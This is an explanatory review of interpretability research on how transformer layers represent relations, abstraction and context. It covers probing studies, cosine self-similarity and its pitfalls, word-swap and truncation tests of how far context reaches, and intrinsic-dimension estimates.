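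In a later post, *I have been poking around with LLMs*, Bogdan calls the effect "(lossy) compression" of earlier text. Storage seems the better description. An abstract summary of the opening would drop some detail, for instance by treating an apple and a pear alike, but the test doesn't require any such loss. A probe could predict "edible" just as well from a faint trace of the exact word "apple" at "explore".

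The test is also unusually sensitive because the filler never changes. Any difference between two texts' vectors at "explore" must come from the target words, so a probe can detect a trace of them that would be lost among the varied content of an ordinary document. Detecting that trace does not show that the model uses it.

### Two peaks in an 80-layer model

Bogdan repeated most of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The larger model matched the small one on object-scene and relatedness ratings, and did better on the food test, the hard analogies and the buried texts. On all four tests of relations and analogies in short texts, accuracy peaked in layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. The pattern was clearest in what the attention and feed-forward steps added to the residual stream.

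The peaks in the two models can be compared by relative depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained linear maps between the layers of a small and a large Qwen model and found that layers at the same fraction of the total depth matched best. The small Llama's relation peak lies at 29% to 43% of its depth. The large model has one peak at 15% to 20% and another at 31% to 41%. If Llama models behave like Qwen models, the large model's later peak corresponds to the small model's only peak, and the earlier one needs explaining.

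Bogdan offers two explanations and calls both speculative. The first is that the model has separate hierarchies for short stretches of text and for the wider context, and the short-text hierarchy feeds the other. The second is that the dip marks layers where the model gathers information from the wider text, then uses it to update what it represented at the first peak. The main evidence for both is the layers at which the changes occur. In the attention outputs, the dip for short texts coincides with a rise for buried ones, and buried content is most readable in the residual stream around layer 35, close to the second peak.

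However, a text like "A church and organ" has no wider context. Either explanation would work only if the layers carried out the same steps whether or not a text had such context. That is possible, since every text passes through the same layers, but Bogdan did not test it.

It isn't clear that size causes the double peak either. The post reports that the double peak recurs in Qwen-2.5-72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in the much larger Deepseek-V2.5-236B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Smaller models can have several peaks too. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measured how far apart the average vectors of contrasting texts lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. Across 35 models and seven concepts, such as negation and causation, the curves had an average of 2.2 peaks. In Pythia-1.4B, the concept of temporal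 order peaked at layers 4 and 12. Henry counts a peak that stands out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and these concepts are not Bogdan's relations. Still, the result weakens the case that double peaks appear only in very large models.

In the second half of the large model, the accuracy of probes on the attention outputs also zigzagged, rising at one layer and falling at the next. Bogdan measured this by correlating each change in accuracy with the one that followed, and found an average correlation of −0.33. Changes two to four layers apart were essentially uncorrelated.

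Random noise produces much the same pattern. If one layer scores high by luck, accuracy rises at that layer and falls at the next, so noise alone would give a correlation of −0.5 between neighboring changes and zero between changes further apart. The small model's −0.41 is even closer to −0.5. The large model provides better evidence for real alternation because its ups and downs tended to fall at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, against 0.06 in the small model. Bogdan reads this as coordination between adjacent attention layers. However, some of the seven experiments reuse the same words with filler added, so they are not fully independent.

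### More words and few examples

As abstraction increases along Bogdan's ladder, the number of words also increases, much as span length did in the BERT studies. The probe also reads from a later word, and the task probably gets harder. Any of these changes could explain the difference between an early and a late peak.

The model also has to build an analogy in stages, because it can't compare two relations before it has represented each of them. That would push the answer into deeper layers even if the answer were not abstract. A useful control would be to ask whether four words alternate between long and short, which also involves all four words but depends only on their surface form. If this control peaked as deep as the analogies, the depth would reflect how the model combines words.

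With only 60 word pairs and 50 analogies, chance could easily move a peak by the two layers that separate relations from analogies. Bogdan also doesn't say whether both orders of a word pair, or all the variants of an analogy, stayed on the same side of the train-test split. If "church and organ" was in the training set and "organ and church" in the test set, the probe could partly succeed by recognizing the pair. A chance high score at a single layer can also create a peak. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) guards against a similar problem by requiring confirmation at two consecutive depths before recording where a probe starts to succeed.

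Later studies of analogies have not reproduced the full sequence from objects to relations to analogies. In the closest, *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct pairs of short stories that shared either an underlying theme or merely similar nouns. Probes on individual attention heads distinguished the two kinds of pairs best in the middle layers, averaging 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30. The peak isn't near the output, even though the stories are much longer than Bogdan's analogies. But Lee and colleagues did not probe simpler relations in the same way, so the result can't confirm that order.

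Their other experiment comes closer to testing for an order across the layers, but it offers little evidence of one. It used analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which the model should complete with "George Orwell". To find out what the vector at "Jane Austen" contained at each layer, they inserted it into a separate prompt and checked whether the output mentioned facts connected with her or the relation "author of". Both kinds of information followed a similar course across the layers at this position, whereas in a strict hierarchy the facts about the single entity should come first.

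McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested narrative analogies in small Llama 3 models by using probes to rank stories by how well their underlying lesson matched that of a given story. Every layer scored between 0.33 and 0.35, where 1 is a perfect ranking, so there was no meaningful peak. We can learn little about depth from such a weak result. The small models may not represent these analogies well, since Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about 0.82 when asked directly.

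In the same study, scores for one feature rose across layers for a shallow reason, the proximity of passages in the text. The feature was parallel phrasing in Augustine's sermons, and scores rose from about 0.74 in the first layers to above 0.93 around layers 8 and 9. That rise could be mistaken for growing abstraction, but parallel passages tend to be close together, and ranking by distance alone scored 0.98.

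### Concept Depth: abstraction or difficulty

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, propose a different ladder, which runs from factual tasks through emotional ones to reasoning. They describe it as an order of abstraction and of complexity, and argue that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained linear probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets with yes-or-no labels. These are some of the accuracies for Gemma-7B, in percent:

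| Dataset | Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Is this city in this country? | 59.0 | 95.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Counterfact | Is this factual statement true? | 49.6 | 69.6 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 77.6 | 72.9 |
| STSA | Is this movie review positive? | 66.8 | 89.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| StrategyQA | Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 51.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 67.5 | 60.4 |
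| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up after several people act? | 69.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 57.0 |

Probes for the two reasoning tasks reach their highest accuracy in later layers than probes for Cities do. They lose most of that accuracy by the last layer, so "deeper" here means the middle of the model or slightly beyond.

However, Jin and colleagues group Counterfact, one of the two factual datasets, with the reasoning tasks because it also needs deeper layers. An example from Counterfact is "Kanata South Ward is in Wisconsin", and one from the other factual dataset is "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic". The two statements are equally abstract, but far more people, and presumably far more training texts, mention Lodz, so difficulty explains the difference in depth better than abstraction does.

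The classification is also partly circular. Jin and colleagues count a dataset as easy if probes succeed at an early or middle depth and as complex if they succeed only deeper or not at all, so they were almost guaranteed to find that complex tasks need deeper layers. They support the grouping with the accuracy of three chat models on the same questions, but the accuracies match it only loosely. The paper counts CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, and sarcastic headlines as easy and StrategyQA as complex, but the chat models averaged 65% on CommonClaim, 66% on the headlines and 70% on StrategyQA.

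CommonClaim probably looks easy in the early layers mostly because its labels are imbalanced. In LLaMA-7B, the first-layer probe was already 74% accurate, but its F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of a label with few false alarms, was 0.03. A probe gets such a result by giving almost every statement the more common label. By the middle of the model, accuracy had barely changed, at 75%, but the F1 score had risen to 0.48.

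The prompts also vary in length. The Cities prompts are one short sentence plus an instruction, while the StrategyQA prompts include a worked example several sentences long about the burial of Queen Elizabeth. The curves can also move when the concept stays the same. In Gemma-2B, putting a random "aaa" or "bbb" before each text delayed the rise in accuracy to later layers for both movie reviews and sarcasm.

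*Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations* (2026) also provides evidence that difficulty affects depth. It probes for how concrete or abstract a concept is. Probes accurately separated very concrete concepts from very abstract ones in shallow layers, but were less accurate on finer distinctions. Across models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The probes test for concreteness in both cases, but large differences are easier to detect.

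But models don't always use deeper layers for harder tasks. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 models and measured how much this changed later computation. Harder math problems did not rely on deeper layers than easy ones did, and neither did questions with more reasoning steps. This method measures which layers the model uses, whereas a probe shows what can be read out from a layer, so both results can hold. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens found that logical reasoning became readable at earlier layers than some other categories in four models. Those probes identified what kind of task a prompt contained, which may take only a few telltale words, and they had only 215 prompts for 16 categories.

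### Keeping the number of words fixed

A fairer test of abstraction would vary the meaning while keeping the number of words constant. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, did this for four relations between words: same meaning ("happy" and "joyful"), opposite meaning ("happy" and "sad"), more general ("dog" and "animal") and more specific ("dog" and "beagle"). They used 1,000 pairs per relation, placed every pair in the same three sentence frames, and used different words for training and testing.

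In Llama 3.1 8B, peak accuracy ranged from 98% for opposites to 74% for synonyms, and opposites were the easiest and synonyms the hardest in all three models tested. Despite this 24-point gap in accuracy, the peak layers followed no consistent order, which counts against explaining Bogdan's ladder by difficulty alone. The peaks were also hard to locate, since the confidence intervals on their depth were wide even with more than ten times as many pairs as Bogdan used. Diera and Scherp conclude that most of the signal lies in the middle layers, partly because its average depth, weighted by accuracy, is near the midpoint, but any nearly flat accuracy curve would also have an average there.

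Category level can also be varied by changing one word in a sentence. In *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024) used sentences such as "I like ravens and other birds" and "I like ravens and other animals", which have the same number of words but differ in how abstract the category is. They compared these with "I like ravens and other people", whose category is about as general, and "I like ravens and other crows", where the second noun names something similar to ravens. A linear classifier using BERT's attention weights identified the type of sentence 75% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The classifier combined the weights from all the layers, so its results can't show whether BERT needs more layers for "animal" than for "bird".

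Neuroscientists use a definition of abstraction that could be applied at each layer. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) explains that a concept is abstract in this sense if its direction stays the same across contexts. For example, the step from red to blue should point the same way for squares as for circles. Bogdan's food test comes close to this, because a probe trained on what herbivores eat had to work for carnivores. But it covers only one relation, so it can't show whether more abstract relations generalize at deeper layers.

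## Measuring how much, and how far back, context affects each layer

Probing tests for one chosen property, so it can detect the use of context only when that property depends on other words. A more direct test is to change the surrounding text and measure how much a token's vector changes at each layer. Researchers have put the same word in different sentences, deleted everything but the last few tokens, and swapped a single earlier word for another. These experiments broadly found that context affects deeper layers more, but some of the measures are easy to misread.

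### The same word in different sentences

The word "dog" can appear in a sentence about a dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. If a layer's vector for "dog" is the same in both, the model has added no context to it by that layer. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made this comparison in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, using words that occurred in at least five different contexts.

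The comparison relies on cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors but not on their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The self-similarity of a word w at a given layer is the average cosine over all pairs of its occurrences:

SelfSim(w) = 1 / (n² − n) × Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

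Here n is the number of contexts and vⱼ is the word's vector in context j. If a word occurs in three sentences and the cosines between its vectors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its self-similarity is 0.8. Lower values mean that context changes the word's vector more.

This number is misleading by itself because the vectors in a layer lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have vectors that point in similar directions. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, although they share only the 10. In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

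Ethayarajh therefore measured the average cosine similarity between random words at each layer and subtracted this baseline from the self-similarity. If the baseline is 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors in different sentences are less alike than the vectors of random words. With this correction, average self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. It was lowest in GPT-2, where it was almost zero in the last layer.

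However, self-similarity can't exceed 1, so the corrected score can't exceed 1 minus the baseline. If random words have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even a layer that ignored context would score only 0.01, which looks like extreme context dependence. The near-zero score in GPT-2's last layer is therefore partly a result of the narrow cone. Dividing the corrected score by its highest possible value would make the maximum 1 in every layer.

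Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities at every layer, although "the" doesn't have several meanings as "bank" does. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of contexts in which a word occurs affects its self-similarity more than its number of senses does. In a decoder, the self-similarity of "the" may also be low because its vector has to help predict the next word, which depends almost entirely on the earlier text.

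Self-similarity also can't show how context changes the vectors. As self-similarity fell in ELMo, words in the same sentence became more alike. In BERT they mostly became less alike, though they stayed more alike than random words. In GPT-2 they were hardly more alike than random words.

### When a few numbers dominate the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated how much each number in a vector contributes to the cosine between two vectors, and found that between one and five numbers dominated in every transformer they tested. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 numbers contributed 97% of the average cosine between random words. In two layers of XLNet, a single number contributed more than 99%.

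These few numbers also determined which words appeared similar. After the researchers removed just one number from the vectors at BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant numbers to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. Many of these numbers responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in a text. Two vectors for the same word can therefore have a low cosine because the word appears in different positions, even if the surrounding words barely change its meaning.

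Mean-centring subtracts a layer's average vector from each token's vector, which removes the part that all tokens share. In the example above, it would remove the 10 and leave (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring reduced the average cosine between clusters of vectors from 0.362 to 0.002 in layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small decoder.

Mean-centring isn't always enough. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dominant numbers also varied so much between tokens that they still controlled the cosine after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which also divides each number by its standard deviation:

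z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that number across many tokens. After standardization, the cosines between word vectors in nearly all layers agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the dominant numbers and found that the results were extremely sensitive to them. On their own, the 2019 curves are therefore weak evidence that context dependence rises with depth.

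Newer models have the same problem, though the cone is not always narrowest at the same depth. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of the overall average vector in Gemma-2 grows from 25 to 424 across the layers. In the deeper layers, the distance between this vector and the average vector for a given token is typically only 0.6 to 0.7 times that length. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that cosines between words in Llama models jump at the second layer, drop back, stay fairly stable through the middle and rise again toward the end. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which the cone was narrowest in the middle layers of decoders. Uncorrected cosines could follow any of these patterns across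 the layers even if the use of context did not change.

The first token of a text can cause an even larger error. Decoders often develop very large activations there, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the vectors of tokens with such activations stay nearly the same whatever the input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each text and found that, in Qwen2 and Phi-3, these activations gave almost any two texts a cosine of about 1.000, even if the texts contained unrelated words. The researchers had to leave out the first token to get usable results.

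### Cutting off the distant text

Self-similarity shows that context matters but not how far away the relevant words are. The truncation test from Google DeepMind's interpretability team measures this distance by using mean-centred cosines to compare a token's vectors with and without the earlier text. If a layer uses only the last five tokens, deleting everything before them should leave the token's vector at that layer unchanged.

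The team wanted to know whether roughly the first 10% to 20% of layers specialize in nearby text, since a model may need to join word fragments before it can use more distant information.

With five tokens left, the cosines were much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. They fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly leveled off. Even in the early layers they were below 1, and they usually stayed below 1 with ten tokens left, so those layers also used some text from further back. The team suggests squaring a cosine to estimate how much of a vector two runs share. A cosine of 0.9 gives 0.81, which would mean the runs share about 81 of 100 independent pieces of information.

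Nearby tokens substantially change the vector even in the first layer. When the team deleted everything except the current token and the marker that begins a text, the vectors after that layer already matched the originals much less well than they did with five tokens left. The team ran this test because high early cosines might have had a simpler explanation. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so the vector might still have consisted mostly of the current token's embedding and barely changed whatever text was missing.

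At the last layer, the cosines rose again, so the missing text mattered less there. The researchers suggest that the middle layers also store information for predicting later tokens, while the last layer needs only what helps predict the next one, which often depends on just the last few words. They were surprised that the change happened in a single layer, because they had expected it to develop over several. The rise also doesn't quite fit the idea that context dependence stays high near the output while abstraction falls, because context dependence fell slightly too in this test.

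Cosines differed widely between kinds of tokens, which the median doesn't show. With ten tokens left, ordinary words and word fragments had very high cosines after the first layer. Common words such as "and" and "they" had lower ones, and punctuation had lower ones still. This fits Ethayarajh's result for words like "the", although the two tests change the context in different ways. The researchers suggest that the model must first join a fragment to its neighbors, while a common word's meaning is already clear, so the model can use more distant text sooner. A comma's representation may also contain a summary of the clause before it.

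Part of the result for punctuation may come from a change in position. Deleting earlier text moves a full stop closer to the start, where full stops and line breaks sometimes develop the very large vectors described above. The full stop's vector could therefore change regardless of which words were deleted.

Attention patterns support the idea that early layers join word fragments. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how strongly the last piece of a two-token word attends to the first piece. This attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to about 90%. For single-token words, attention to the preceding token had a much smaller early peak but was higher in later layers than it was for split words.

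Besides joining fragments, early layers also gather information from longer stretches of text. Three of the 12 attention heads in GPT-2's first layer attend mainly to the last five tokens, but six others spread their attention over about the last 50, with weights that fade exponentially with distance. Together, these six heads approximate a weighted count of recent words, ignoring their order. Some units in the first feed-forward step use this count to respond to Spanish or religious text. GPT-2 can therefore detect in its first layer that a text is religious, which is a fairly abstract property because passages with very different wording can share it.

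### Swapping one word

Deleting text removes many words at once, so it can't show how much influence each word had. Researchers can measure this by changing one word and tracking the effect through the text that follows.

*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) used an earlier version of this approach that replaced whole passages. It adapted the method from brain research and applied it to LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a running state forward. The test took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, kept the part after ", and", and replaced the part before it with text from elsewhere in the novel. On average, the effect of the replacement lasted longer in the higher layers, but units within a layer differed widely. Even in the highest layer of the word-level model, about 70% of units lost most of the effect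 within three words, and only about 13% kept it for more than seven.

In *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023) fed the smallest GPT-2 model 600-word passages without punctuation or capital letters. In each passage, they replaced one word with one of the five most likely alternatives, as judged by another language model. They then measured how much each unit (one number in a layer's vector) changed at the replaced word and at every position after it.

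They averaged these changes over many passages and swaps, and divided by the change at the swapped word itself, where it was always largest. The result, θ, starts at 1 and declines with distance. Of the curves they tried, this one fitted best at every layer:

θ(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

Δ is the number of positions since the swapped word. The first term is a power law, which shrinks more and more slowly as Δ grows, so some influence remains at long distances. The second is an exponential, which shrinks by the same fraction with every additional word. c sets the share of the power law, and a and b set how fast the two terms decline.

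All three numbers changed with depth in GPT-2. The median c rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. The median a fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, and the median b fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6. At these values of b, the exponential term falls after one word to about 1% of its starting value in layer 2 and to about half in layer 6.

At a distance of 20 words, the exponential term is practically zero in both cases, so only the power law matters:

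early: 0.108 × 21^(−1.022) ≈ 0.005

late: 0.274 × 21^(−0.512) ≈ 0.058

The swap has about 12 times as much relative influence with the late values. The curve gives these results at other distances:

| Distance from the swapped word | Early values | Late values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.064 | 0.554 |
| 5 words | 0.017 | 0.132 |
| 20 words | 0.005 | 0.058 |
| 100 words | 0.001 | 0.026 |

The table shows the size of the trend, but neither column describes a real layer, because the medians come from different layers. The figures are relative to the effect at the swapped word, so they could rise because distant words matter more or because the swapped word's own vector changes less.

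These results suggest why long spans needed more layers in the BERT probing studies. If a word has little effect on the early-layer representation of another word 12 positions away, a probe for the relation between them has to read from a later layer, even if the relation is simple.

The steep early decline can be consistent with first-layer heads that cover 50 tokens. If a head averages 50 words equally, changing one of them changes the average by only about 2%. A test that swaps one word will therefore record a tiny effect at any distance, even if deleting the whole passage would have a large effect. Small effects in a word-swap test don't prove that a layer doesn't use distant text.

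The larger LLaMA model also became more sensitive to distant words in deeper layers, and the same type of curve fitted its sensitivity. Its rates of decline changed much less than GPT-2's, so most of the change came from the rising share of the power law. RoBERTa, which can use words on both sides, was about equally sensitive to past and future words, and its overall trend was similar to GPT-2's.

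In every layer of a GPT-2 model with random weights, swapping a word had the largest effect at the swapped word itself and the same effect at all other distances. GPT-2 must therefore have learned to give nearby words more influence.

### Whether sentence boundaries matter

A word's influence might depend on sentence structure as well as distance. To test this, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated 12-word sentences, again without punctuation, and checked whether swapping a word affected the next sentence less than the rest of the word's own sentence.

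The measure compares pairs of positions that are equally far apart. Word 12 ends the first sentence and word 13 begins the second. Swapping word 13 and measuring the change at word 18 spans five words within one sentence. Swapping word 12 and measuring at word 17 spans the same distance but crosses a sentence boundary. The researchers subtracted the second change from the first and repeated this for other distances and for all four boundaries. Zero means boundaries make no difference, and a positive result means they reduce a word's influence.

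In GPT-2, the median rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. The median was similar for sentences of 8 and 36 words, and a measure for 6-word noun phrases rose similarly across the layters. LLaMA and RoBERTa showed the same rise, while the untrained GPT-2 stayed close to zero.

The sentences were unrelated, so the later layers might have ignored words only because they were irrelevant. Skrill and Norman-Haignere therefore tested 84-word excerpts from real paragraphs, each with a 12-word sentence in the middle. The effect of the boundaries still grew with depth but was somewhat smaller, probably because neighboring sentences in real text are related.

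Paragraph boundaries didn't have a stronger effect than sentence boundaries, as they should have if later layers tracked larger and larger units of text. This is weak evidence against such a hierarchy because ChatGPT wrote the test passages, each paragraph had only three sentences, and the topic didn't always change between paragraphs.

### Texts of thousands of tokens

Newer models can process far more than 600 words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test how these models use distant text, but none repeats the word-swap test layer by layer over tens of thousands of tokens.

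The closest match is *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates how much information the vectors in each layer of Llama 3.2-1B contain after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 tokens. At every layer, the estimate rose as the preceding text grew longer and then leveled off. It leveled off later in deeper layers, as one would expect if those layers used context from further back. But the method measures how much the vectors vary across texts, which is only indirect evidence of how far back a change in the text would still affect them.

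Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found the strongest effect of context in the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B. They treated the vectors of successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned. In one test, the model received a sequence of words generated by a random walk on a 6-by-6 grid. Each square was named with an ordinary word, so the model could learn which words were neighbors only from the sequence. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model predicted valid moves better, and the path of vectors became straighter in layers 15 to 25. For ordinary prose, the path was also straightest in these layers and became less straight in layers closer to the output.

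This differs from the steady growth in the word-swap results but doesn't contradict it, because a distant word can still change a late vector even if the path through that layer has stopped getting straighter. The straightening also didn't appear consistently in prompts with a few worked examples, so it is not a general measure of context use.

Attention heads in the same layer also differ greatly in how much they use distant text. In *Autonomy-of-Heads*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how far back each head in Qwen2.5-7B attends, on average, in texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. The pattern across layers and heads stayed largely the same at all lengths. In layer 15, one head attends to relevant tokens anywhere in the text, while another attends mostly to the first and most recent tokens.

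Yang and colleagues then hid a passkey in a text of 32,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to retrieve it. They limited some heads to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed when they limited the heads that their method had identified as long-range, but limiting the others first had little effect. *DySCO* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that fewer than 5% of heads copy tokens from distant text. An average over a whole layer can easily miss so few heads.

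However, a head's context reach can exceed its attention distance. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes how information can travel in steps. One token takes information from its neighbor, a later token takes it from that one, and after several layers a token can carry a summary of text far behind it. A late head that attends only to the last few tokens may still receive information from thousands of tokens back.

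For the same reason, a deep layer can have a long reach without collecting any new context itself. Csordás and colleagues found that the amount attention adds to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the stream's size, drops sharply around the middle of the model. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked 32-layer models "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector for "Italy" with one for "France" from another prompt. Replacing it before roughly the last third of the layers changed the answer to "Paris", but replacing it later left the answer as "Rome", so the information needed for the answer had already been copied from that word's position.

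Not every task follows this pattern. On questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B needed the earlier tokens' vectors to keep developing almost to the last layer. On short arithmetic problems, removing attention from only the highest layers of another model was enough to reduce its accuracy to chance. The layer where a model stops gathering context therefore depends on both the model and the task.

Distance also affects what kind of information attention can use. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B encode position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors, some quickly and some slowly. The fast rotations distinguish neighboring tokens, and the slow ones distinguish regions of a document. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that only the slow rotations matter beyond a few thousand tokens, so attention finds a distant token by its content and rough location. The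 exact order of distant words can remain available only because the model added it to their vectors when it processed them with their neighbors.

Influence doesn't always decline steadily with distance, either. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) estimated each token's influence on the output from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the first and most recent tokens had high influence. The word-swap curves would mostly hide a peak at the start of the text, because they average over swaps in many positions and record only the distance between the swap and the affected word.

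### How much distant text predictions need

Distant words may have little influence because of the text as much as the model. If the last sentence is usually enough to predict the next word, training does little to make a model's vectors depend on a word from 2,000 tokens earlier.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a correct prediction requires. They selected cases in which a model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full text. They then gave it only the last 32 tokens and added more until it made the same prediction with at least a 20-point lead over the second choice. Unlike the Google DeepMind team, they kept every token in its original position and blocked attention to the excluded tokens, so the results don't depend on moving tokens closer to the start.

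In documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, including government reports and book chapters, 75% to 80% of these predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The results were similar for Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The figure is higher than it would be for all text because the selection excludes every word that the models failed to predict, some of which might have depended on distant information.

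A model can predict the same top word from a short passage as from the full text, but give the alternatives very different probabilities. When Vakilian and colleagues used a stricter test that required the whole set of probabilities to match closely, many more cases needed a large part of the text. Among the shorter documents, cases tended to need either very little of the text or nearly all of it.

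An average over ordinary text is a poor measure of what a layer can do when distant information matters. A model might use only the last 50 tokens for most words but retrieve a name from 5,000 tokens back to answer a question. Yang and colleagues' passkey test measures this long-range retrieval, while an average over word swaps mostly measures how much context the model uses for most words.

The vectors seem to have more in common with earlier text than the predictions require. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a token's vector by combining the vectors of the tokens before it. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variation. They didn't necessarily cause that much of it, since the vectors in a passage about cooking, for example, may be similar just because the words are related.

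### A changed vector does not identify the information

All of these methods measure how much a vector changes but not which information changed. If replacing "violin" with "cello" shifts a vector 20 words later, that vector may contain the instrument's exact name or something more abstract, such as how low it sounds. Both could produce a change of the same size.

Researchers can test what kind of information a layer keeps from earlier text by changing that text in specific ways. Chien and colleagues shuffled the words in the earlier passage instead of replacing them. Much of the effect of context in their LSTMs came from which words were present, but several units retained earlier text for longer when it was in a coherent order. In a transformer, researchers could compare the effect of replacing words with synonyms to the effect of replacements that change the meaning, choosing both kinds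 so that they change the word's embedding by similar amounts. If a layer keeps the meaning of distant text but not its wording, the synonyms should have a much smaller effect than the other replacements.

A probe can also identify what remains of the earlier text, as in Bogdan's tests with buried words. Even then, the size of a change in a vector is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Timkey and van Schijndel's dominant numbers determined the cosines but barely affected the predictions. Changing one digit of a password might alter a later vector only slightly but change the model's answer completely.

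## The geometry of each layer: dimension, neighbours and shared directions

Geometric methods compare the positions of thousands of vectors at each layer, rather than testing for one chosen property or changing the text. For example, if a layer represents meaning but not wording, two sentences with the same meaning should have vectors that are close together, even if their wording differs.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbors

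Points along a coiled wire have three coordinates in space, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to tell them apart, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. Similarly, a layer's vectors may each contain 4,096 numbers but vary in far fewer independent ways.

The simplest estimate, TwoNN (two nearest neighbors), comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbor, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. Suppose that the points lie evenly across this small region in d dimensions. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. A ball's volume grows with the d-th power of its radius, so a ball of radius r₂/m takes up (1/m)^d of that volume. This fraction is also the probability that r₂ is at least m times r₁:

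P(r₂/r₁ ≥ m) = m^(−d)

On a line, where d = 1, half of all points have a second neighbor at least twice as far away as the first, compared with only about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions. As *Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (2026) points out, the ratio of these distances doesn't depend on how crowded the region is. The estimate of d therefore still works when the density of points varies, as long as it changes slowly.

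Let μᵢ be the ratio r₂/r₁ at point i. The probability density of a single ratio, which *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives explicitly, is d μ^(−d−1). For N independent ratios, the logarithms of these densities add up to:

N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ

The best-fitting d makes this sum as large as possible. Setting its derivative, N/d − Σ ln μᵢ, to zero gives:

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

For five points with ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, the logarithms are about 0.020, 0.049, 0.095, 0.140 and 0.182. These add up to 0.486, so d = 5 / 0.486 ≈ 10.3. Real estimates use thousands of points.

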